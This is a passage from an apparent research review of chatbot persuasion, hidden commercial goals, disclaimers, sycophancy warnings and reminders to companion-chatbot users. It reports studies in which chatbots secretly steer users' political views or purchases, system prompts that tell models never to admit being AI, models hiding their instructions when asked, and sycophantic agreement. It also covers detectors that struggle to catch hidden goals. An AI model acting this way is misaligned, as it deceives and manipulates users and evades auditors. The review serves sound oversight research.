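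It was harder to tell whether the company had told the model to promote something, because models sometimes promote the same option without any instruction. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell instructed pitches from spontaneous ones, scoring it by how often it rated a random instructed pitch as more suspicious than a random spontaneous one. Guessing would again give 50%. The detector scored 95% when the instructions did not ask the model to hide its goal. When they did, it scored 61% on models whose replies it had trained on and 53% on others.

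Training on examples of hidden goals raised the second figure to 84%, but companies can invent new ways of hiding them. Exploitation remained about as easy to detect as before. An outsider can therefore sometimes tell users which tactic a reply uses by reading its text, but has much less basis for telling them the intent behind it.

False alarms would be more common in everyday use than in these tests, where half of the examples were positive. Suppose 1 reply in 100 is manipulative and a detector correctly classifies 90% of manipulative replies and 90% of honest ones. It would flag about 11 honest replies for every manipulative one it flagged, and users would soon learn to ignore its tags.

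A tag also doesn't show how much a reply is changing someone's mind. Shen and colleagues scored their conversations with several existing detection methods, and the scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The strongest correlation was 0.14, for a general rating of persuasiveness. These methods all used a general-purpose model without special training, so specially trained detectors might do better. But a reply can contain flattery that has no effect, or steer people without any recognisable tactic.

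### Hidden steering in everyday use

In most of these experiments, people discussed the same subject the chatbot was trying to influence them on. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and other standard features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

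In the stealth group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could mention the policy at most once per conversation, briefly, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, users in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

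| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth assistant had few opportunities because economic problems came up in only 1.8% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the platform for everyone, but 40% of the stealth group still never encountered the policy.

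Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. For people who received the intended argument because of the secret instructions, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The mentions were also short, with a median total of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named the policy, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

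The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, which favoured it in the comparison. In an earlier test on the same platform, about 60% of a chatbot's effect on views of social media remained after three weeks. If the overt conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would still be about six times as large as the stealth effect.

Some users in the stealth group noticed the persuasion. On average, the group was slightly more likely than users of the unmodified assistant to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12), and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). Their trust in the platform and their actual use of it did not differ significantly, so the commercial cost of being noticed might be small.

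These results make disclosure rules look more useful in politics than their weak enforcement would suggest. A campaign that ignores the rules and hides its aim has to limit how often and how forcefully its chatbot argues. If the chatbot argues at length, it can have a large effect, but users and regulators can see what it is doing. Disclosing its intent would still be worthwhile then, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card halved persuasion among people who already had some suspicion.

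The reasoning does not extend to shopping or personal advice, where the user raises the subject. Every conversation with a shopping assistant gives it a chance to promote a product. Smith and colleagues' chatbot moved people by 15 points in one conversation without revealing its agenda, and in the bookshop experiment the covert chatbot roughly doubled the share of readers who picked a sponsored book. A chatbot can therefore hide its aim without losing much influence when people have come for a recommendation.

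Velez and colleagues also tested only one issue and one restrained strategy. They chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it fits into many conversations, so a more divisive issue would probably have produced a smaller effect. They paid users to hold at least ten conversations a week, which created more opportunities for persuasion than usual. But users knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, and this mild forewarning could have reduced the effect.

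A determined company could go beyond inserting a sentence or two and train a model to be more persuasive, or have it favour certain sources whenever users ask about politics. Even the 1-point change in support estimated in this study could matter in a close election, although the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Who could verify a declared aim

The company or campaign that deploys a chatbot writes its instructions, so it is the obvious source of information about the chatbot's aims. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register their chatbots' commercial goals. An auditor could then look up a goal instead of trying to infer it from the chatbot's replies. A register would make it easier to hold a company to what it declared, but would not reveal whether the declaration was false or incomplete.

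System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, are better evidence. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and found that about 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users. One instruction was for the model never to say it was an AI, and another was to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking". That 40% also includes products with instructions that lift restrictions on offensive content, so it does not measure how many products have a hidden persuasive aim.

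Companies have legitimate reasons to keep these prompts private, such as protecting against attacks. Lin and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors review the prompts in confidence and certify those that meet a standard. Auditors would still need to know that a company uses the prompt it submitted.

Technical checks can help only a little in exposing hidden aims. *AgentProv* (2026) compared how much text AI model providers reported processing with how much the researchers had sent. Five of nine services reported extra tokens (the short units into which models divide text), which suggested a hidden prompt. However, three of the five had only about one extra token, too little for a persuasive instruction, and the count does not show what the added text says. *AEX* (2026) describes digital signatures that tie a model's reply to the user's request, but these do not rule out a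 hidden prompt, and they fail if the signer is dishonest.

Asking the chatbot is no more reliable. In a post hoc analysis, Velez and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2, one of the two models they used, kept its instructions confidential when asked. A model can also steer people without instructions from the company that deploys it, so even an honest company may have nothing to declare. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions. One model disclosed this steering in about half of its critical replies, so users could not count on being told.

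Developers can instead train models to refuse some hidden aims, and users don't need a warning where the refusal works. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's goal in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever the instructions. The newest Gemini model tested followed such goals and exploited users' distress and financial strain.

Outside auditors can also test how a chatbot behaves. Velez and colleagues argue that auditors could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Jiang and colleagues found hidden goals hard to identify, but their detectors judged one reply at a time. An auditor can ask the same question many times and compare the answers with those of an unmodified model. If the unmodified model always recommends the refund and the airline's version often recommends the voucher, the airline should explain the difference.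 *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) likewise argues that companies should disclose commercial influence on the whole distribution of a system's recommendations, which no single answer can reveal.

Such a test might have caught the stealth assistant. When Velez and colleagues tested their final instructions on 100 opening messages from real users, the assistant raised basic income in 30% of conversations when set to argue for it and 23% when set to argue against it. But an auditor would have to think of testing messages about jobs and money, and would need access to the unmodified model. The assistant also chose its side based on each user's earlier answers, and a company could set it not to persuade users with unfamiliar accounts. Auditors would therefore need transcripts from real users as well as their own test conversations.

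## Disclaimers and over-reliance on advice

A chatbot with no hidden aim can still give bad advice. Jaidka and Cai cite a patient who spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's dietary suggestion. Companies usually guard against this with a disclaimer. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, quotes the one ChatGPT carried in January 2026: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information."

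Researchers often judge disclaimers by whether people trust the chatbot less afterwards. But lower trust helps only if people come to doubt wrong answers more than right ones. A disclaimer that reduces over-reliance can still leave users worse off if it makes them reject too much correct advice, which is called under-reliance.

### The arithmetic of calibrated trust

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users either accept each answer or reject it and decide for themselves. When they decide for themselves, they are right half the time. Without a warning, they accept 76 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. They decide the other six questions themselves and get three right, so they make 79 correct decisions. The table compares this with two possible warnings.

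| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Questions users decide themselves | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 76 | 18 | 6 | 79 |
| Blanket warning | 56 | 13 | 31 | 71.5 |
| Warning that helps users tell right from wrong | 74 | 8 | 18 | 83 |

The blanket warning makes users more suspicious of every answer. They accept five fewer wrong answers, so the warning would look successful in a study that measured only over-reliance. But they also accept 20 fewer right answers and make 7.5 fewer correct decisions. With the more helpful warning, they accept ten fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones, and make four more correct decisions.

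The result depends on *q*, users' accuracy when they decide for themselves. Rejecting a wrong answer gives them a chance *q* of being right, while rejecting a right answer gives them a chance 1 − *q* of being wrong. A warning that makes them reject *W* more wrong answers and *R* more right ones changes the number of correct decisions by *qW* − (1 − *q*)*R*. For the blanket warning, this is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −7.5.

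That warning would do as much good as harm if *q* were 80%, the system's accuracy. The two figures match because the extra answers that users reject are right as often as the system's answers in general. Such a warning helps only people who are more accurate than the system, a group that shrinks as systems improve.

The calculation weights all mistakes equally. If accepting a wrong answer about diet could put someone in hospital, and rejecting a right one only means an extra call to a doctor, a blanket warning may be worthwhile even though it lowers the number of correct decisions.

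Under-reliance is also a problem in medicine. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people physician-checked answers to medical questions and attributed the same answers to a doctor, a chatbot, or a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised. In the second of their two studies, with 1,230 British adults, people were less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI had been involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. Disclosing only the source thus made people more reluctant to follow sound advice. However, participants were judging other people's cases, and similar shares saved a link to the supposed chatbot service (18.5%) and the supposed doctors' service (19.3%).

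### Notices that a chatbot can be wrong

General disclaimers may have less effect than either warning in the example. In October 2023, Greussing and colleagues asked 508 German adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles. Everyone read the same conversation between a user and a chatbot, but some first saw a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible problems with quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Those who saw it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was below the minimum the researchers had set in advance.

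Many participants had not absorbed the disclaimer, as 55% failed a check on what they had read about the chatbot's data. However, the results were much the same among those who passed. People's existing attitudes towards chatbots predicted their trust far better than the disclaimer did.

In the experiment, trust was about 0.14 standard deviations lower with the disclaimer, but with a sample of this size the true difference could be anywhere from zero to twice that. A larger problem is that the chatbot's information was correct, so any drop in trust caused by the disclaimer would have meant doubting good information. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether disclaimers help people catch mistakes.

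In a second experiment, without a disclaimer, Greussing and colleagues told 1,059 people that the same information came from either the chatbot or a scientist. Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness 5.11 out of 7 and the scientist's 5.64, a much larger difference than the disclaimer had made.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argues that disclaimers can create overconfidence because users take them as a sign of honesty. The paper's experiment does not support this conclusion. In it, 52 people, most of them highly educated, each read about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one at the top, in ordinary type at the end, or in bold at the end. Participants rated how much they trusted each text, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

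The participants did not make any decisions, and Todkar did not measure whether their confidence was justified or compare trust with and without a disclaimer. The claim about overconfidence is based on written comments, including one from a participant who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

The ratings of influence are also hard to interpret. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 for texts with no disclaimer and 3.40 for texts with a bold one, and placement made no significant difference overall. Since participants reported moderate influence from a notice they never saw, their ratings probably reflect something else, such as general caution. Some people may well trust a chatbot more because it admits to making mistakes, but Todkar's data cannot show how common this is or whether it leads to worse decisions.

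### Confidence scores and evidence

A disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. An uncertainty statement can help because it varies with the model's confidence. But Jaidka and Cai explain that standard tests of language models reward guessing confidently over admitting uncertainty, so chatbots may give wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones.

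Uncertainty statements also have problems. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research in which language models were often overconfident when they stated how sure they were, especially on specialised subjects. It also cites a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy of an earlier kind of AI system, in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

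The arithmetic above suggests another reason. Someone who would be right only half the time on her own should still accept an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. Knowing the answer is uncertain doesn't change what she should do unless she has a better alternative, such as looking it up or asking an expert. An uncertainty statement is therefore most useful when it comes with a way to check the answer.

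Other aids have mixed results. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, whose interventions reduced over-reliance on a language model but did not improve appropriate reliance, much like the blanket warning in the example. They also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were shown sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

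*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim when a language model answers questions about research papers. The 26 participants used both this interface and an ordinary one. They trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less when they could see the evidence, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance. Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern, however, with their DISARM interface, which reduced trust in a chatbot more than it reduced people's intention to follow its advice.

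### Explanations and visible "thinking"

Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they answer, and many chatbots display this text, or a summary of it, as the model's "thinking". Palod and colleagues tested whether this text helps people recognise wrong answers. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each version.

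| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures do not fit this. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw the reasoning accepted right answers more often and wrong answers about as often. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since that argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

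Arguments for and against the answer produced the most balanced improvement, as people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This resembles the helpful warning in the worked example. But each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and acceptance of wrong answers fell by only about 7 points.

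Which aid is better also depends on how often the system is wrong. When half the answers were wrong, the full reasoning and the two-sided arguments led to equally accurate judgements. If people accepted answers at the same rates in the worked example, where 80 of 100 are right, they would make 74.6 correct decisions with the reasoning and 72.4 with the two-sided arguments. Accepting every answer would give them 80.

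People's impressions of the reasoning were a poor guide. When they found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Reasoning that people found unhelpful tended to accompany wrong answers, so it gave them a useful reason for doubt.

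Some displays of "thinking" contain no reasoning about the problem. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 Americans ask a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Some participants first saw a panel that stated the chatbot's intentions for five seconds. One version promised empathy, and another promised expert guidance based on reliable knowledge. The chatbot generated its advice from the same instructions in every version.

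The promise of expertise raised scores for "understanding and trust" from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Only one of the four questions behind this score was about trust, and the other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of the chatbot's competence did not change significantly. The promise of empathy made the chatbot seem warmer but did not significantly raise understanding and trust.

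Any trust that people gained from the promise of expertise was unwarranted, because nothing in the instructions made the advice more expert. The five-second pause may also have increased trust, as one participant said it helped them trust that the chatbot "was taking its time to answer me seriously". Cox and colleagues did not test whether people became more likely to follow wrong advice.

### Warning users that a chatbot tends to agree with them

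A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts in personal relationships. Chatbots that took people's side made them less willing to repair the relationship than chatbots that did not.

A warning about sycophancy could be more useful than a general disclaimer because it shows users which answers to doubt. Someone who knows that a chatbot tends to agree with her should discount its agreement and take its disagreement seriously, but in practice labels have had little effect.

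*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* compared three banners above a chat in which the chatbot was told to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. The first banner disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI, and had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third also warned that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

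People's belief that they were in the right was 0.08 standard deviations lower with the second banner than with no banner, and 0.09 lower with the third, but neither difference was statistically significant. However, the 95% confidence intervals include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, so the banners could have had a small but meaningful effect. For people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, the third banner's interval (−0.12 to 0.09) does rule out an improvement of 0.15.

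Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment also cannot show what share of the chatbot's influence the labels removed. If sycophancy had raised people's belief that they were right by 0.3 standard deviations, a reduction of 0.09 would be nearly a third of the effect. Even so, the labels had a clearer effect on trust than on influence, whereas the reverse was true of Orchinik and Rand's political warning.

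One possible explanation is that people who saw the labels felt about as understood, validated and cared for as people who did not. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused in political discussions.

Training people to ask better questions seems to help a little. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people with little experience of chatbots rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios. Participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The more wrong items their first ranking included, the more wrong items the chatbot recommended. Their final rankings were worse when the chatbot repeated more of their errors.

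After two scenarios, all participants watched a video that explained sycophancy. Some then received general advice on writing prompts, while others learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. Compared with the general advice, this training cut by 74% (95% confidence interval 27% to 91%) the odds that the chatbot would put a wrong item at the same rank as the user had. But the chatbot was no less likely to include the wrong item somewhere in its list, and final rankings did not improve. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that the model may repeat items simply because they appear in the conversation. If so, users who know about sycophancy still pass on their mistakes whenever they share a draft answer.

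### Whether perfect reasoning would protect a warned user

Some people have become certain of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. One accountant came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and his delusion continued even after he suspected his chatbot of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test whether someone who knew about sycophancy and reasoned perfectly would be safe from such delusions.

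The simulated user starts with equal belief in a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states one of the claims, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and mentions one. It chooses at random when giving an impartial reply and picks a fact that supports what she just said when giving a sycophantic one. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule. In some versions, the chatbot can also make facts up.

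A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user even if it mentions only true facts. When she voices a false claim, an impartial reply supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can choose between two facts, so it can support the claim whenever at least one of them does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she doesn't know that the chatbot is selecting facts, she gives each one full weight as evidence. She then becomes more likely to repeat the claim, and the chatbot supports it again.

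Telling the simulated users about sycophancy let them estimate from the chatbot's replies how sycophantic it was and discount what it told them. Far fewer became 99% confident in the false claim, though some still did. When the chatbot could invent facts, informed users were at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot if 10–50% of its replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, they noticed the pattern and stopped believing the chatbot. A chatbot that presented only selected true facts misled informed users more often than one that invented facts, probably because its sycophancy was harder to detect.

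These simulations cannot show how much a warning would help real people. The simulated user reasons better than real people do but learns about the world only from the chatbot, while real people can also consult other sources. A warning to check an independent source might therefore protect them better than a warning just to be sceptical.

Making people ignore sycophantic chatbots altogether would be a mistake. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary language model was measurably sycophantic, but its advice still made people more accurate on average when a question had a right answer. A warning that led people to reject the advice would probably have made their decisions on those questions worse. The advice also brought people's choices closer together, though a more sycophantic version of the model did so less. The paper does not rule out harm in other settings,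 such as politics and conflicts between groups.

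## Emotional attachment and reminders that a chatbot is not human

To limit emotional attachment, which warnings about mistakes or flattery are not aimed at, some lawmakers have turned to disclosures and reminders that a chatbot is not human. Their theory is that people depend less on a companion chatbot when they remember that it is a machine.

The theory needs testing both when a user first meets a chatbot and after the user has become attached to it. An initial label might weaken a bond as it forms, especially if the user would otherwise have taken the chatbot for a person. Later reminders usually reach people who have always known that the chatbot is a machine and became attached anyway. Researchers have tested initial labels in several experiments, but the evidence on reminders is indirect.

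### Making friends with a labelled machine

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 students in Germany. The studies used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same questions and read each other's answers. Some participants got eight small-talk questions, and others got eight personal ones, for example about their most treasured memory.

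The researchers had collected the partner's answers in advance from six human students and from PaLM 2, a Google language model that they asked to invent six students and answer as them. They added short waits so that the exchange seemed live. Before and after the main questions, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost fully overlapping.

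In the first study, all participants believed their partner was human. After the personal questions, they felt closer to the AI's invented students (4.48) than to the real ones (3.85), a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. After small talk, they felt closer to the real students, but the difference was not significant. The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words.

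The second study used only the personal questions and told some participants that their partner was an AI. The table shows how close people felt afterwards. The figures in the bottom row are approximate because they come from averages that Kleinert and colleagues published for larger groups.

| What participants believed | Real students' answers | AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
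| Partner is an AI | about 3.70 | about 3.75 |

On average, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation (*p* = 0.028). It accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in closeness that the other factors left unexplained.

The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The AI's lead nearly disappears in the bottom row of the table, which fits that claim. But the test of whether the label changed the lead was not significant (*p* = 0.155), so the label may have lowered closeness by a similar amount for both kinds of answer.

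People who read the AI's answers grew closer to their partner even when they knew it was an AI. Their closeness rose by 1.02 points, about three quarters of the 1.33-point rise among those who thought the partner was human. More than half of the final gap between these two groups existed before the first personal question, when participants had exchanged only basic details such as name, age and field of study. Labelling the partner as an AI seems to have made people feel less close at the start and may have done little to slow the bond after that, although the study was too small to be sure.

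The AI label might have less effect with a real chatbot than it did in this experiment. The partners in the experiment could not respond to anything participants wrote, the conversation lasted about 15 minutes, and the model was already old when the paper came out. Anyone who believed the label could also work out that the partner's treasured memories were made up, so a label might matter less for a chatbot that responds attentively to users and doesn't claim to have a past.

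### Comfort from a labelled machine

Labeling a message as AI-written also reduces how much empathy people find in it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reviews two earlier sets of experiments. In the first, by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), people described a difficult situation and received a reply from a human or an AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood, but people rated any reply lower when it was labeled as AI-written. In the second, by Rubin and colleagues (2025), an AI wrote every reply, and people found the replies more empathetic when they were labeled as human-written. This benefit shrank when people suspected that the human had used AI to edit the reply.

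Particle.news' *Experts Urge Mandatory Safeguards for Emotionally Responsive AI* summarises nine experiments with more than 6,000 people, probably the same research by Rubin and colleagues. Participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a reply from a human rather than get one from an AI immediately.

The label doesn't always matter. Wenger and colleagues also describe a study in which outside observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when the labels were accurate. But those observers were judging messages to other people, and someone who needs comfort may care more about whether a person wrote the message.

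People also feel less empathy for the narrator of a sad story when they know an AI wrote it. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* (Shen, DiPaola and colleagues, 2024), 985 people wrote about an experience of their own and then read similar stories by a person and by ChatGPT. Empathy with the narrator of ChatGPT's stories was 0.27 to 0.40 standard deviations lower when readers knew who had written them. The drop was larger for stories that ChatGPT had written in response to the reader's own, but even when labeled as AI-written, these scored about as high as the human stories (4.02 against 3.93 out of 5). The data are from June 2023, when few people had read much AI writing.

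Wenger and colleagues ran four studies in which people repeatedly chose whether to get a sympathetic reply from a human or an AI, and the labels were always true. People chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard.

In the most realistic of the four studies, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to one or two of them. The AI's replies scored 0.26 points higher than the human replies on a seven-point scale. However, participants had chosen whether the AI or a human would respond to each situation, and they may have given the AI the ones that were easier to answer well. The human replies also came from strangers, and a friend might have written better ones.

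In this setting, an identity disclosure let people act on a preference for human company, which they could not do if misled. The AI's replies still comforted those who chose them. About a quarter of participants in that study chose the AI most of the time. If these are the people who go on to use companion chatbots, the average effect of a label overstates its effect on the users lawmakers worry about most.

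### How bonds develop when people know

Users of AI companions can become very attached to them. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Got emotional wellness app* (2025), the psychologist Julian De Freitas described a study in which users said they felt closer to their AI companion than to a close human friend, with only family members ranking higher. But people who choose a companion app may differ from other people, so researchers have also assigned people to use chatbots for several weeks.

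In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Of these, 155 finished. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

Everyone in the chatbot group knew that Replika was a chatbot, but they differed in how much they thought it could feel, plan or be conscious. People who had said at the start that they wanted company or someone to talk to attributed more of these qualities to it (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness, measured separately, did not predict this (0.03). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that lonely people may not want to engage with anyone, whereas people who want company have a reason to see a mind in whatever they talk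 to.

Users who saw Replika as more human-like also reported larger effects on their social lives (a correlation of 0.52), and these effects were mostly positive. Reminders that a chatbot cannot feel are meant to change these beliefs. If the beliefs cause the effects, a successful reminder could remove a benefit along with the risk. The correlation does not establish causation, however, because enjoying the chatbot may have led people both to see it as more human and to credit it with improving their lives.

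Few participants formed a habit of using the chatbot. Four weeks after the study, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had carried on for at least a while, compared with 62% of the word-game players. Only 6 of the 65 chatbot users were still using the chatbot. This suggests that most people who try companion chatbots don't form a habit, but it also means that such trials include very few of the people reminders are supposed to protect. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that psychologically vulnerable people were more affected, but with 31 people in that group, they could have detected only a large difference.

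*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse on all four measures, although the associations were small.

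Heavy use may have made people more dependent, or people who were already lonely or dependent may have used the chatbot more. The trial cannot separate these explanations because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum. If heavy use does increase dependence, a reminder could help by interrupting a long session, regardless of its content.

Guingrich and Graziano also summarise smaller studies. In a study by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), 89 people discussed personal matters with general-purpose chatbots for five weeks. They became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them. In an older study by Croes and Antheunis (2021), 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. They came to like it less and confide in it less, and did not consider it a friend at the end. Mitsuku predates large language models,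 so they may just have found its conversation tedious after a while.

In these studies, people who knew they were using a chatbot sometimes grew attached and sometimes lost interest, so knowing is not enough to prevent attachment. None of the studies varied whether people knew, so they cannot show how much stronger the attachment would have been if people had not known.

### The argument that reminders may do harm

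In New York, a companion chatbot must give users a reminder that it is not a person at least once every three hours. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may be useless or even harmful. Their article is an opinion paper and presents no new data. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the argument, and Campos-Castillo explains it in an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*.

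Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are not talking to a human. A reminder gives them no new information, and knowing this did not keep them from becoming attached.

People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, believing that it won't judge them, tease them or turn classmates or colleagues against them. Confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them, so reminding users that a chatbot is a machine could lead them to confide more and become more attached.

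The researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress. They describe a "bittersweet paradox", in which users draw real comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is not a person. A reminder might make someone with nobody else to turn to feel even more alone. In the most extreme case, Campos-Castillo fears that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts by suggesting that the companion exists in another reality that the user could join. She points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed such a wish. One message cannot show that a reminder would have made any difference, but the possible harm is serious enough that researchers should take it into account when they test reminders.

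The first two steps of the argument are somewhat at odds. If users are already fully aware that the chatbot is a machine, a reminder should have no effect, good or bad. It can lead them to confide more only if it makes that fact more vivid. But this might also weaken their feeling that the chatbot cares, which is what lawmakers intend. The argument therefore shows that reminders could backfire, but not how likely that is.

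### Whether people confide more in a machine

Experiments provide little evidence that people open up more when they think the listener is a machine. In Kleinert and colleagues' second study, people who believed their partner was an AI wrote about 8% less than those who believed it was human (182 words versus 198). They devoted the same share of their words to themselves, their feelings or other people, so they disclosed slightly less overall.

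*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a very small experiment with a similar result. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues had 22 people talk to two chatbots that followed an identical script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, even though most suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. However, their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions, and they rated it as slightly friendlier.

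The link between confiding and closeness is also uncertain. In Kleinert and colleagues' first study, people felt closer when their partner disclosed more (a correlation of 0.24), but their own disclosures were not significantly related to closeness (0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.27). If that holds for companion chatbots, the stories a chatbot tells about itself may strengthen the bond more than what the user tells it.

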